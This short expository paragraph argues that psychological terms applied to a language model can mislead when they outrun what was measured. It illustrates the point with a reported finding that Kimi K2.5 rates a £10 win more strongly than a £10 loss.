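A psychological term is misleading when a conclusion depends on a part of its meaning that nobody measured. A simple check is to replace the term with a description of the measurement. For example, Marks and Vollberg found that Kimi K2.5 gives a £10 win a stronger rating than a £10 loss when it rates each alone. Saying that it "enjoys winning more than it dislikes losing" adds a claim about experience that their data cannot support.
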